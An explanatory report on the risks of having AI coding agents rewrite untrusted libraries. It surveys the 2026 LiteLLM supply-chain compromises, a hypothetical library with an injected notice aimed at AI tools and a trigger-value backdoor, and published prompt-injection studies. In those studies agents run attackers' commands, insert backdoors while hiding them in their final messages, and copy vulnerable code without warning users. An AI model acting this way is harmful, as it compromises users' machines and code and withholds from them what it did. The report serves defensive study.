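# Can an AI agent safely reimplement untrusted code it has already read?

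## What does it mean to rewrite untrusted code safely?

Most programs consist largely of code that somebody else wrote. A developer who needs to fetch a web page or read a spreadsheet usually installs a library, a package of ready-made functions that other people maintain, and the library usually brings in other libraries that it depends on. A developer can now instead ask an AI agent to read the library and write a replacement that does the same job. In this report, "the original" means the untrusted program that the agent reads, including its comments, documentation, tests and build files, and "the rewrite" means the program that the agent produces.

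People often have an agent rewrite code because they do not trust the original, but the agent normally has to read the original to replace it. Someone who tampered with the original may have left text in it that steers the agent, or a flaw that the agent copies into new code that looks clean.

### Agents, source code and binaries

A coding agent is a language model together with a program that lets the model act on a computer. The program sends the model a text containing the user's request, standing instructions from the tool's developer, and a list of actions the model may use, such as opening a file or running a command. If the model outputs a request to open a file, the program opens it, adds the contents to the text and sends the whole text back to the model. This can repeat hundreds of times before the model reports that it has finished.

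A model's context is the text it can read while it produces its next output. Partway through a rewrite, the context may hold one paragraph from the user and many pages of a stranger's code. Both reach the model as text, so a code comment worded as an order arrives in much the same way as an order from the user, and the model has to work out from wording and position which one to act on. An injected instruction is text that someone places in the original code to make an AI agent that reads it do something its user did not ask for. Security researchers call the general attack prompt injection, which the newsletter Marcus on AI describes as a malicious user giving a system input that makes it act for the attacker. In a rewrite, the user is honest and the malicious input comes in with the files.

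Source code is the text that programmers write and read. A compiler is a program that translates source code into a binary, a file of instructions for a processor. Very few people can read a binary easily. Python uses an interpreter, which executes the source more or less directly. But Python packages also go through a build, which gathers files into an archive for download, and the archive can contain things that the public source does not. Reading the source therefore helps people understand the program on the machine only if nothing went wrong in producing that program from the source.

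A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can exploit, whether or not anyone planted it. A backdoor is deliberately planted behaviour that gives the attacker something the user would not allow. The two overlap because a careful attacker will make a backdoor look like an honest mistake, so that it differs from a real mistake only in intent.

The software supply chain is everything a finished program depends on before it runs: its libraries and their libraries, the compiler, the build machines, the package index, and the accounts of everyone allowed to publish to it. An attacker who gets into any of these can reach users who have never heard of that part.

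### The LiteLLM compromise of March 2026

LiteLLM is a Python library that gives a program one interface to many companies' language models, so it often runs where the access keys for all of them are stored. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of it on PyPI, the index Python programmers download packages from. Trend Micro's *Your AI Gateway Was a Backdoor* traces the attack to Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM ran in its build process. Attackers had compromised the scanner and used it to collect credentials, including the ones for publishing LiteLLM.

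Version 1.82.7 of LiteLLM went up at 10:39 UTC with malicious code in the file that runs its gateway, so the code ran only when a program loaded that file. Version 1.82.8 followed thirteen minutes later and added a .pth file, a type of file that Python processes every time it starts. The programmer Willison (2026) explained in *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8* that installing the package was therefore enough to trigger the malware, even if no program used it. The malware searched for more than fifty kinds of secret, including server login keys, cloud and database passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and command history. It encrypted what it found and sent it to a web domain that resembled LiteLLM's own. On many machines it also installed a backdoor that checked a server every fifty minutes for more programs to run.

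Accounts differ on how long the bad versions of LiteLLM were available. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives about 40 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine. Roughly half of that time passed before the first user complained, and the rest before PyPI acted. PyPI's figure is the better one to use because PyPI carried out the quarantine and breaks the time down. LiteLLM also told anyone who had installed the package up to 16:00 UTC that they might be affected. People and automated systems downloaded the bad versions more than 119,000 times, or nearly 800 times a minute, compared with a usual rate of about 1,700 a minute for all versions. PyPI estimated from these rates that 40 to 50 per cent of installations took whatever version was newest.

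Mozilla.ai's *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* stresses that LiteLLM's public source code on GitHub stayed clean throughout, so anyone who had audited the repository would have found nothing. Callum McMahon, a researcher at FutureSearch, discovered the malware by accident while testing an AI code editor plugin that pulled in LiteLLM indirectly. The malware started a new Python process, which ran the .pth file again and started another process, until the machine crashed. InfoQ (2026) reported Andrej Karpathy's view that without this bug, the malware would have gone unnoticed for much longer.

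Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI and former head of AI at Tesla, had posted about the attack on X the same day. King of Computer Media's *Karpathy Issues Stern Warning* (2026) reproduces the start of the post, which begins "Software horror" and lists what a plain installation command was enough to expose. *Andrej Karpathy Warns of "Software Horror" After Massive Python Supply Chain Attack* quotes Karpathy's warning that with any dependency "you could be pulling in a poisoned package" from anywhere in the tree of libraries beneath it. Karpathy preferred to have a language model "yoink" simple functions, that is, reproduce them in the developer's own code. *PyPI supply chain attack via litellm and the dependency risk problem* defends the idea and likewise limits it to logic that is easy enough to write on the spot, such as reading a settings file.

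### Why people rewrite

According to gu-log's *TL;DR* (2026), in February 2026 Karpathy was using torchao, a library for training neural networks with low-precision numbers, and suspected that the part he used amounted to very little code. He asked Anthropic's model Claude to look at how torchao did the job, see whether it could "rip out" the function, and write one self-contained file that other code could call in the same way. In five minutes, Claude produced 150 lines that passed tests for giving the same results and ran 3 per cent faster. This is about the strongest case for rewriting, but no one suspected torchao of containing anything harmful. Matching the original's results is a sensible goal only if the original contains nothing its user would want to remove.

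Whatever its quality, a rewrite stops the user from receiving the original's future releases. Those releases can be malicious, as one of LiteLLM's was on 21 October 2026, when the project was compromised for a second time. Jensen and Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, trace the compromise to a master key that the company had published by mistake in May and never revoked. An attacker used the key to steal the GitHub access token of the organisation's owner, then pointed LiteLLM's release system at a malicious repository. One stolen token started the release and another approved it. The security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads, according to Martin (2026) in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*. A developer who had replaced LiteLLM with a few functions of their own in April would not have received the malicious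 release, even if those functions had carried over an old flaw.

Developers can get the same protection with less work. They can pin a dependency, which means accepting only one exact version and checking the file's digital fingerprint. LiteLLM's official Docker image (a ready-to-run copy of the software) escaped the March attack because it pinned its dependencies. PyPI also recommends a cooldown, a setting that makes the installer ignore any release younger than, say, three days. Both malicious sets of Python packages were gone within hours, so a three-day cooldown would have kept out either. A rewrite would be hard to justify if bad new releases were the only worry, but it also leaves less code and no tree of further libraries underneath it. When attackers published a malicious version of the French company Mistral's Python library in May 2026, LiteLLM (2026) reported no exposure, because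 its developers had written their own calls to Mistral's service and never used the library. However, a rewrite also stops receiving the original library's security fixes, so whoever owns it has to notice when one is needed.

People also rewrite code for reasons other than security. chris.eidhof.nl's *Integrating Dependencies into LLM-Assisted Projects* describes "melting" a library into one's own project by pasting in its files and adapting them, after which the developer owns the code. *Does that dependency spark joy?*, by the developer of the newsletter service Buttondown, describes copying in about half a dozen packages, rewriting another half-dozen, and replacing general-purpose interface components with smaller, faster ones built for the purpose. Other people want the program in another language. Others want to escape the original's licence, which was the issue in the disputed rewrite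 of the Python library chardet. The satirical site Malus mocked this motive by offering "clean room as a service" (Willison, 2026). People with any of these motives may have no particular reason to distrust the code they give an agent, so they may take fewer precautions than someone responding to a known attack.

This became ordinary because the agents got better. Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy's judgement from February 2026 that they "basically didn't work before December and basically work since".

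### What the attacker controls

Whether a rewrite is safe depends on what the attacker can do. The attacker here controls every byte of the original, including the code, comments, manual, sample data, build scripts and tests, but not the language model, the tool around it or the user's request. However, the attacker can test drafts on the same publicly available models before publishing anything.

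This assumption is pessimistic. The March attackers never altered LiteLLM's public source, though the October attacker came closer, with owner access to all of the company's GitHub repositories. The assumption is still useful because it rules out some tempting shortcuts. Agents often run the original's tests on the rewrite and report that they pass, but if the attacker wrote the tests, passing shows only that the rewrite does what the attacker wanted tested. Documentation is no more reliable. A manual can present a dangerous setting as a convenience, and an agent that checks the code against the manual will find that they agree.

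### Three demands

"Safe" covers three separate demands in this setting, and a rewrite can meet any two of them and fail the remaining one.

One requirement is that the agent do no harm while it works. An agent that reads an injected instruction might send the user's passwords to a stranger and then deliver flawless code. An agent can also cause harm without being fooled by text. If it had installed litellm 1.82.8 to see how the package behaved, it would have triggered the theft the next time it started Python. The amount of damage depends on what the agent can access. In the October attack, the owner's token came from an experimental platform where LiteLLM ran AI agents. The agents needed a token to propose code changes, and the company had given the platform one with no limits on its use. The malware released that month also searched for coding agents' configuration files, according to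 OSV's *MAL-2026-2144* (2026), an entry in a public database of vulnerable and malicious packages.

Another requirement is that the new source contain nothing the user would reject. This is broader than having no vulnerabilities, because it also rules out things like advertisements and false copyright notices, which don't harm anyone's computer. It is hard to check because users can reject only what they notice and understand, and they often hand the job to an agent to avoid reading the code.

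The remaining requirement is that the binary match the source. Even a perfect rewrite is unsafe if the compiler or build machine adds malicious code to it. Both LiteLLM attacks worked this way, though the packages were Python archives rather than compiled binaries. According to OSV, the malicious files in the October release were absent from the public source for that version and were inserted when the package was built or uploaded. LiteLLM's own release pipeline had "built, signed and published" the result, so the signature was genuine. Scanning the finished package may miss such additions. The same OSV record includes an entry from Amazon Inspector, an automated scanner, which reported finding no credential-stealing code in that release.

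### An example library with four planted faults

A hypothetical library makes these demands easier to compare. Programs use it to download an archive from a server, check its publisher's digital signature, and unpack it. The library works well and has a clear manual, but an attacker has planted four faults in it.

The notice is an injected instruction, written as a comment near the top of a source file, for AI tools to copy a certain text into every file they write. A compiler ignores comments, so the notice doesn't affect how the library runs, and a human reader might mistake it for odd legal boilerplate. It works only if an agent obeys it. The text then ends up in the rewrite, and possibly in unrelated files that the agent edits in the same session, where other agents may read it later.

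The open check concerns the download. When a program makes a secure connection, it should verify the certificate that the server presents to prove its identity. The library can do this, but the setting is off by default, so anyone able to intercept the traffic can pose as the server. According to the manual, leaving the setting off avoids connection errors. Many honest programmers have made the same choice for that reason, and nothing about the open check shows that it is malicious. An agent that accurately reproduces the library's behaviour will also reproduce this insecure default.

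The secret value is a backdoor in the signature check. The library refuses archives with bad signatures, but it skips the check if one field of the archive contains a particular value. That value is the trigger, the input or condition that switches a backdoor on. No ordinary archive contains it, so the library behaves correctly in every test that its users are likely to think of. The backdoor is more dangerous in combination with the open check, because an attacker who can pose as the server can supply an archive that contains the value, and the user's program will unpack whatever is inside.

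The helper file is a compiled program that comes with the library and runs during installation. According to the manual, it speeds up unpacking. It has no source code, so an agent that reads the library's text learns only the file's name and its claimed purpose. The helper file can do harm before any rewriting starts if the agent installs the original library to study it. It can also end up in the rewritten library if the agent finds that the new build fails without it and copies it across unchanged.

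## Can text in the code take control of the agent reading it?

The notice in the example library works only if an agent obeys an order it finds in a file. Agents sometimes do, because a language model has no separate channel for commands.

Databases used to have a similar weakness. An attacker could type a database command into a web form, and a carelessly written site would pass it on for the database to execute. Programmers learned to send the site's command and the visitor's data separately, so that the database never interprets the data as a command. Language models have no equivalent protection. The tool around the model marks which parts of the context came from the user and which from a file, but the markers are part of the same text, and no mechanism stops the model from following an instruction in a file. Developers train models to give the user's words priority, and the resulting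 tendency is often strong, but a well-written file can still overcome it.

Some attackers forge the markers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analysed a public competition in which 464 people tried to plant instructions in material that AI agents were reading. Text that imitated the markers or the model's own reasoning was among the most effective against Anthropic's and OpenAI's models.

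The problem is harder because an agent that rewrites a library should follow some of the instructions in its files. The manual explains how to run the tests, an error message names a missing step, and a licence may require that a copyright notice stay in place. An agent that ignored all of these would be safe from injected instructions but not very useful. The agent therefore has to judge which instructions serve the user's purpose, and an attacker will try to make a malicious instruction look like one of them.

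The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, concludes in its *Exploit Brief* that no change to the models themselves can cure this vulnerability. That is fair if a cure means a guarantee, but attacks succeed far more often on some models than on others. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 attacks that had each worked on at least one model, 53 per cent worked on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL and 2.5 per cent on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

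### Where an instruction can sit

Comments are the obvious place to put instructions for an agent. TechTalks' *New prompt injection attack weaponizes fine print to bypass safety* (2025) describes a program that would give an attacker remote control of a computer. Its comments directed AI tools to a second file and told them to declare the project safe. When asked to analyse the program, Google's gemini-cli reported that it was only a calculator.

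Documentation may be an even better place to plant instructions, because agents tend to open a project's README, its introductory file, early on. Most README files use a format that allows hidden comments, which an agent sees when it opens the raw file but a person viewing the formatted page does not.

Coding tools look in a project for a file of standing instructions for the agent. This makes sense when the user or a colleague wrote the file, but in an untrusted library, an attacker may have written it. Researchers at AI Now also got their attack to work through such files, and suspect that agents treat them more leniently than other text.

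Other text reaches the agent only when it runs the code. Error messages and the names of failing tests appear in the output, which the agent then reads. An attacker can put instructions in either, and can have the program assemble them as it runs so that a search of the source files won't find them.

### Harm during the work

In *Your AI, My Shell*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) measured how often injected text could make a coding editor run a command. They tested Cursor and GitHub Copilot, two editors with built-in agents, using rule files, which are standing instructions that developers often download from one another. They put 314 instructions into these files, covering 70 techniques from a public catalogue of attackers' methods. The instructions described each task, such as listing secrets or creating a user account, in neutral language. The researchers then asked the editor to tidy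 up a codebase according to the rules.

When Cursor chose the model, between 67 and 84 per cent of the attacks succeeded, depending on the project. In a comparison of editors and models on one project, Claude 4 Sonnet ran the attacker's command in 69 per cent of cases in Cursor and 52 per cent in Copilot, while Gemini 2.5 Pro ran it in 77 per cent and 41 per cent. The editor evidently matters about as much as the model.

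These conditions were nearly ideal for an attacker. Both editors could run any command without asking for approval, the models date from mid-2025, and the text was in files whose instructions agents normally follow. The scoring was also generous, since a command could count as a success if it matched only part of the intended one. However, manual checks found that about 90 per cent of the successes completed the whole task.

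The findings about wording may hold for longer than the measured success rates. In a smaller test on Cursor, Liu and colleagues rephrased the user's request and even replaced it with a different task that didn't mention the rules, but 15 to 19 of 20 attacks still succeeded each time. When they changed how the injected text presented its command, two of the versions succeeded only 0 and 1 times out of 20. Careful phrasing of the request therefore does little to protect a user, but an attacker can gain a lot by trying several versions of the injected text.

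*Claude Code*, a 2025 post on security researcher Johann Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, describes a flaw in Anthropic's coding agent of the same name that Anthropic has since fixed. While reviewing untrusted code, the agent could be led to run a single command that sent access keys to an outside server, without asking the user first. The command hid the keys in the look-ups that computers use to find internet addresses.

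Later attacks relied less on obvious orders. *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine* (Hall and Engelbrecht, 2026), published in June for 0din, Mozilla's AI security programme, demonstrates one such attack. A developer asks Claude Code to get a newly downloaded project running. The project fails to start, with an error message that names a setup command. Claude Code runs the command as a routine repair, which starts a script that fetches a line of text from the internet and executes it. The attacker then controls the developer's account and can change the fetched text at any time without altering the project.

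Hall and Engelbrecht say that the project contained no malicious code. That is too generous, because a script that executes whatever a stranger's server returns is a well-known danger sign. But they are right that the agent never saw the text that did the damage, and that each step looked like ordinary setup. They show that the attack can work but don't report how often it succeeds.

AI Now's Friendly Fire attack targets people who ask an agent to check a library before they use it. Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf took a copy of geopy, a Python library for looking up places, and added a compiled program containing their attack, harmless source code that appeared to be the program's, and a script that ran the program. They also added a few lines to the README recommending the script as a security check. When they asked the agent to test the library's security, it found the recommendation, inspected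 the files, judged them safe and ran the program.

The attack worked on Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, and on OpenAI's agent Codex with GPT-5.5. The researchers designed it for Sonnet 4.6 and used it unchanged on the others. In some runs, Opus 4.8 noticed that the compiled program did not match its supposed source, but ran it anyway. The AI Now Institute says it repeated the attack successfully "numerous times" but gives no rate. It also mentions a cruder case, in which the maintainer of the Java testing tool jqwik planted an instruction for agents to delete code. Claude Code detected the instruction and stopped, but other agents did not.

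Rehberger demonstrated on 26 August 2026 that an agent can refuse to run an attacker's program and still run the attacker's code. According to Adlam's *Claude Code Auto Mode*, Rehberger asked Claude Code, using the model Opus 5, to summarise a website, which led it to download and unpack an archive. The agent declined to run a program that the attacker supplied. It wrote its own short decoding script instead and ran it in the folder with the unpacked files. When a Python script imports a standard module, Python normally looks in the script's own folder first, and the attacker had left a file there with a standard module's name. The agent's script was clean, but it loaded and ran that file. Each variant of the attack succeeded in three or four of five runs.

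In a few runs Claude noticed the compromise and tried to stop the malicious process, but the tool's safety check blocked the command. Willison (2026), who reported this, first called the attack prompt injection, but now calls it a "confused environment attack" after accepting a reader's correction that the model had never followed a malicious instruction. An agent rewriting code could be compromised this way even if it never obeyed injected text, because it will often write a small script to see how the original behaves and may well run it in the original's folder.

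Requiring a person to approve each command offers limited protection. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of requests. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, a research company replaced one request with a plainly dangerous command, and only 13.6 per cent refused it. Auto mode, in which a classifier reviews commands instead of the user, blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Anthropic was making the case for its own product, and the testers were working on projects that weren't theirs, so they may have been less careful than usual. However, their refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after fifty requests, and a long rewrite can easily produce that many.

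### Harm written into the rewrite

An injected instruction can also change the code that the agent writes without affecting the user's computer. Dziemian and colleagues describe one attack that makes an agent insert a backdoor when its user has asked it to fix a bug. Their competition had 15 coding scenarios, with injected text in places such as comments and configuration files. Across 13 models, 2.51 per cent of attempted attacks in these scenarios succeeded, compared with 4.82 per cent against agents using tools such as email.

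In most scenarios, an attempt counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its closing message hid it. The headline rates therefore understate how often the agents did what the attacker wanted. Opus 4.5 had the lowest headline rate, 0.5 per cent, but the more resistant models took the harmful action in 1 to 3 per cent of attempts. In more than half of those cases, the closing message failed the competition's test for concealment, so some users would have learned that something was wrong. That would be too late for a stolen password, but there would still be time to remove a backdoor, so hiding a backdoor matters more to the attacker.

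An injected instruction can also make an agent copy it into new files. For *Prompts Gone Viral*, a report for the security company HiddenLayer, Yeung (2025) hid an instruction in the README of a project template and presented it as a software licence. It told agents to reproduce the whole text in every file they created or edited. When Yeung asked the coding agent Cursor to create a project from the template, Cursor wrote a new README with the instruction hidden inside and added a line of code that contacted HiddenLayer's website, as the supposed licence required. Three other coding agents, Windsurf, Kiro and Aider, also copied the text into new files.

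The next agent to open one of those files reads the same instruction, even if it never had access to the original. Yeung attributes the effect partly to the weight coding models give to licences. This weight is justified, because many real licences require every copy to carry a notice, and an agent trained to ignore such requests would remove notices that its user is legally obliged to keep.

Yeung gives no success rate and notes that the attack is easy to spot because it changes many files at once, and that some interfaces show the inserted text as the agent writes it. These weaknesses matter less in a rewrite, where every file is new and the user may not plan to read any of them. The same loop could also affect an agent that edits its own instructions, but that case belongs with compromised tools.

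### How well current models resist

Resistance to these attacks has improved quickly. In a general test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers who had 15 attempts succeeded 5.5 per cent of the time against Opus 4.8 and 2.0 per cent against Opus 5, which came out in July 2026 (The Decoder, *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*). For coding, Digital Applied (2026) cites the system card of Claude Fable 5, the safety report that Anthropic published with the model in June. Attacks that adapted to the model's responses, with 200 attempts per scenario, succeeded 0.41 per cent of the time against Fable 5, down from 2.09 per cent against Opus 4.8. In the same card, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5, released alongside Fable 5, had the best result so far on a Gray Swan injection benchmark.

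Companies are hard to compare because they report different measures. In early 2026 VentureBeat found that Anthropic published attack success rates for each kind of task and for repeated attempts, while OpenAI gave only benchmark scores and Google only relative improvements. Anthropic's rates for one model, Opus 4.6, ranged from 0 to 78.6 per cent depending on the task and the safeguards, so a single number for a model means little.

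Anthropic also commissioned the company Trajectory Labs to test Claude Code's auto mode. It ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Opus 5, Fable 5 or Sonnet 5. The same attacks succeeded 5.83 per cent of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with automatic review, and 19.03 per cent with full access. But Trajectory Labs had optimised the attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7. If the 720 attempts were independent, zero successes would put the true success rate below about 0.4 per cent, though only for attacks of that kind.

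Five days after Anthropic published this result, *Prompt Injection Experiments with Opus-5 in Claude Code* (veganmosfet, 2026) described an attack on the same model in auto mode. The project contained a single picture, and the user gave only the standard command for having the agent study a new project. In 6 of 10 trials, the agent downloaded code from an untrusted server and ran it, and the classifier allowed this. Rehberger's demonstration followed two weeks later.

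| Test of Opus 5 | Attacks | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark, from The Decoder | General injection test, 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| Trajectory Labs, from Anthropic | 72 scenarios optimised against Opus 4.7 | 0 of 720 |
| veganmosfet | One researcher's attack on Claude Code | 6 of 10 |
| Rehberger, from Adlam | Variants of one attack on Claude Code, no injected order obeyed | 3 or 4 of 5 each |

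The last two tests are tiny and were published because they worked, so they don't show how well the average attack works. But an attacker doesn't need the average attack to work, because they can try hundreds of drafts in private and publish only the one that succeeds.

Repeated attempts make an attack more likely to succeed. In older figures reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a single strong attack succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time, at least one of ten attempts succeeded 33.6 per cent of the time, and at least one of a hundred succeeded 63 per cent of the time. If every attempt had an independent 4.7 per cent chance, the last two figures would be 38 per cent (1 − 0.953¹⁰) and 99 per cent. The measured rates are lower, probably because attacks succeed quickly in some scenarios and almost never in others. An attacker can benefit from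 this by choosing a kind of harm that the model is bad at resisting. In the competition, only 0.5 per cent of attempts against Opus 4.5 succeeded, but those successes covered 13 of the 37 scenarios.

An attack that has worked once can also often be reused, on the same model or a different one. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. Attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44 to 81 per cent of the time on every other model, but those that had worked on Qwen3 VL never worked on Opus 4.5. An attacker who doesn't know which agent will read a library would therefore do best to develop the text against the most resistant model available.

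Real attacks may succeed less often than the competitors' did. The competitors could see the conversation so far and knew which action they had to trigger, and Dziemian and colleagues regard the measured success rates as an upper bound for a single exchange. A developer can also update a model or its classifier after an attacker has finished testing. But someone who poisons a library can guess that a user will ask for a review or a rewrite. They also control every file in the library, whereas the competitors had only one slot to fill.

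A January 2026 review of 78 studies, cited in eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* (2026), found that published defences often fail once attackers adapt to them. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that Anthropic told Rehberger the auto mode classifier is a best effort, and that the real boundary is operating system isolation together with control over network traffic. Some designs go further and give no tools to the agent that reads the original code.

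### What happens to the notice

An agent from 2025 might well have copied the notice throughout the rewrite, as four coding agents did with Yeung's text. A model from late 2026 is more likely to recognise it as an attack, and Claude Code now also warns the model about injected instructions in the files it reads. But following the notice only means adding a comment to a file the agent is already writing, which doesn't look dangerous. Auto mode's classifier checks for actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment, so it has no reason to flag the comment. If the attacker words the notice as a licence condition, even a careful agent may keep it for the same reason it keeps real copyright notices.

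A user can catch the notice fairly easily by searching the rewrite for long passages that also appear in the original, or for a paragraph repeated in every file. If nobody checks, the next agent to work on the rewrite will read the notice as part of its own user's project, which it has more reason to trust.

Better resistance to injected instructions might also protect the user from the helper file, if the agent becomes suspicious enough not to run it. But AI Now's agents ran a similar compiled program after inspecting it and deciding it was safe. An agent that ignores every instruction in the library can still reproduce the open check and the secret value by copying what the original does.

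## Do flaws and backdoors carry over into the new code?

A faithful rewrite reproduces everything the original does, including any backdoor. If a user tells an agent to keep the library's behaviour, that instruction covers any backdoor too, although the user never meant it to. The agent therefore has to decide which behaviour an honest author would have intended and leave out the rest.

This is hard because honest programs are full of odd special cases. For example, a library might read a version field and skip the signature check for a publisher's earliest archives, which had no signatures. In code, that exception looks just like the secret value in the example library. If an agent removes every exception it cannot explain, the new library will reject archives that people still use, but keeping every exception also keeps the backdoor. The agent could normally use the manual, comments and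 tests to tell which exceptions are legitimate, but it can't trust them here because the attacker wrote them.

A narrow request avoids some of this. When Karpathy had Claude take a single function out of torchao, Claude left out everything the function didn't need, and would have left out a backdoor elsewhere in the library too. The secret value is harder to leave out because it is in the signature check, which anyone who downloads archives needs.

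Most experiments on this question use honest mistakes, because thousands of them are publicly documented. The results still provide some evidence about backdoors that imitate such mistakes.

### Copying from flawed code nearby

The best evidence on current agents comes from *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, a 2026 paper by Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues at ETH Zurich. They gave agents identical tasks in projects whose existing code was either secure or insecure, then attacked the code the agents wrote.

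In one half of the study, the agent had to write a new web service in a project that already held up to five finished ones. The researchers combined 24 services with four programming frameworks to get 96 tasks. They covered seven classes of vulnerability, such as letting a visitor read files outside the permitted folder (path traversal) or slip commands into a database query (SQL injection). They prepared a secure and an insecure version of each existing service. The new service didn't depend on the existing ones, and the prompt didn't mention them.

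The other half used five established C and C++ projects, including the video software FFmpeg and the smart-card software OpenSC. The researchers chose 20 places where someone had fixed a memory-safety vulnerability, a flaw that lets a program read or write memory outside the area meant for its data. They removed the code at each place and asked the agent to fill the gap from a short description that didn't mention the danger. Each task had two versions, and only one had similar code elsewhere in the project that contained the necessary safety check.

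An attempt scored 1 if the program worked and resisted every attack in the test, and 0 otherwise. The security gap is the average score with secure surrounding code minus the average score with insecure surrounding code. The task, prompt and tests are the same in both cases, so the gap measures only the influence of the existing code.

In the C and C++ tasks, all five agents succeeded less often when the nearby code was insecure than when it was secure. The drop averaged 35.4 percentage points and was at least 25 points for every agent, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, the newest models in the study. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest drop, from 91 successes in 100 attempts with secure code nearby to 42 in 100 with insecure code.

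In one of the OpenSC tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol reproduced a flaw by copying code from a neighbouring file. The missing code had to add two bytes to the end of a file path, which the program keeps in a fixed amount of memory. The neighbouring file did the same job for a different type of smart card, and Sol copied the relevant block from it in both runs. In one run, the block first checked that there was room for two more bytes, and the attack did not crash the program. In the other, the block had no such check, and the program crashed. Both times, Sol remarked that the neighbouring code matched what the user had asked for.

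The effect was much smaller in the web services, where the researchers tested Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Z.ai's GLM 5.3. Compared with having no neighbours, insecure neighbours lowered the success rate by 3.4 points on average and secure neighbours raised it by 4.4, a gap of 7.8 points. Opus 5's success rate fell by 2.1 points with insecure neighbours, or about 6 of its 288 programs, which could easily be chance. But the effect was in the same direction for all three agents, and when the prompt told them to follow the existing style, five neighbours had more effect than one.

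Sun and colleagues suggest that the C and C++ gap is larger because the agent has to read the surrounding code to finish the task. Their explanation is plausible, but the two halves of the study also differ in programming language, type of flaw and testing method. If they are right, a rewrite is probably riskier than the tasks in either half, because the agent works from the flawed code itself.

The agents were copying particular practices, not just becoming careless around bad code. Flaws in the neighbouring code made little difference when they were of a kind that couldn't occur in the new service.

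### Warnings and hindsight

When Sun and colleagues asked the agents to follow the project's structure and style, the gap in C and C++ widened to between 39 and 55 points. Warning the agents not to bring in bugs from existing code, or reminding them to follow good security practice, narrowed the gap to between 11 and 32 points. With the general security reminder, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in every attempt when the nearby code was secure and in 68 per cent when it was insecure.

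In the web services, agents warned against copying bugs also gained less from secure neighbouring code than agents told to follow the existing style. They seem to have relied less on existing code altogether, without getting better at telling its good parts from its bad ones. A user who warns an agent about the original code might therefore lose some of its sound safety checks. But asking for identical behaviour is close to telling the agent to follow the existing style, the instruction that widened the gap.

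The agents could often recognize the flaws in code they had written. Sun and colleagues went back to flawed C and C++ programs and asked the agent that had written each one whether it contained any bugs. In a separate copy of the conversation, they asked the agent why it had written the code that way.

| Model | Named the copied flaw when asked for bugs | Said it had followed similarly flawed code | Warned the user without being asked |
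|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64.2% | 75.0% | 11.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 75.8% | 78.8% | 0% |
| GLM 5.3 | 69.7% | 75.8% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | not asked | not asked | 5.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | not asked | not asked | 0% |

A user is therefore much more likely to learn of a flaw by asking the agent to review its work than by waiting for a warning. However, the researchers put these questions only to agents that had written flawed programs, so the rates don't show how often an agent would report a bug that isn't there. An agent's account of its reasons may also be wrong, though here it matches the controlled comparison.

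The study's findings may not fully apply to rewrites, because Sun and colleagues only asked agents to add code to a project. They also excluded deliberately planted flaws, though they note that an attacker could exploit the same mechanism. A C or C++ program passed the functional test if it compiled, and the researchers attacked it with only one input, so some of the apparent successes may be useless or vulnerable in other ways.

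An earlier experiment found no significant copying of flaws. In *SoK*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) gave six models from 2024 and 2025 either the vulnerable or the corrected version of 200 short C and C++ functions, then asked for new code. Models that had seen the vulnerable version reproduced flaws only 1.0 to 5.5 per cent more often, which could be chance. The models saw each function without a surrounding project, and the researchers used a language model to look for flaws in the new code. The ETH Zurich tests are a better guide because they are closer to how agents now work and counted a flaw only when an attack succeeded.

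### Translation into another language

Translation is closer to rewriting, because the agent has to reproduce a whole file. In *When Code Crosses Borders*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a collection of 720 files called STED to test how translation affects security. Of these files, 240 contained a vulnerability of a known type, and in the other 480 the vulnerability had been fixed. About 85 per cent of the files came from real projects. Five models translated Java and PHP into Python and Go, and C and C++ into Rust, producing 6,000 translations. Two security researchers compared each translation with its source, and a third decided when they disagreed.

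The vulnerability survived in 65.4 per cent of the models' translations of vulnerable files, and a vulnerability appeared in 36.9 per cent of their translations of fixed files. About a third of these new vulnerabilities came from lost or altered input checks, and nearly another third came from leaving out or misusing a library's security functions.

The models, which included GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, are old by now, and the newest dates from March 2025. Only 63.3 per cent of the translations worked correctly, so some flaws may have disappeared because the code around them no longer worked. The prompt was a translation request with no security advice. In a follow-up on 67 files where translation had introduced a vulnerability, a security reminder prevented 25.4 per cent of the failures for GPT-4o mini and 11.2 per cent for DeepSeek-V3. Adding written analyses of similar past mistakes prevented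 about a third of the failures for both models.

Translations from C and C++ to Rust had the lowest vulnerability rates. Existing vulnerabilities survived in 54.5 per cent of them and new ones appeared in 18.2 per cent, compared with at least 65.7 and 37.6 per cent for every other pair of languages. Rust's compiler tracks which part of a program owns each piece of memory and rejects code that would use the memory after its release. A Rust program also stops if it tries to read past the end of an array. A programmer can bypass these protections by marking a passage "unsafe". Chang and colleagues found no new vulnerabilities in translations that stayed within safe Rust, but many of the translations did not use its protections fully.

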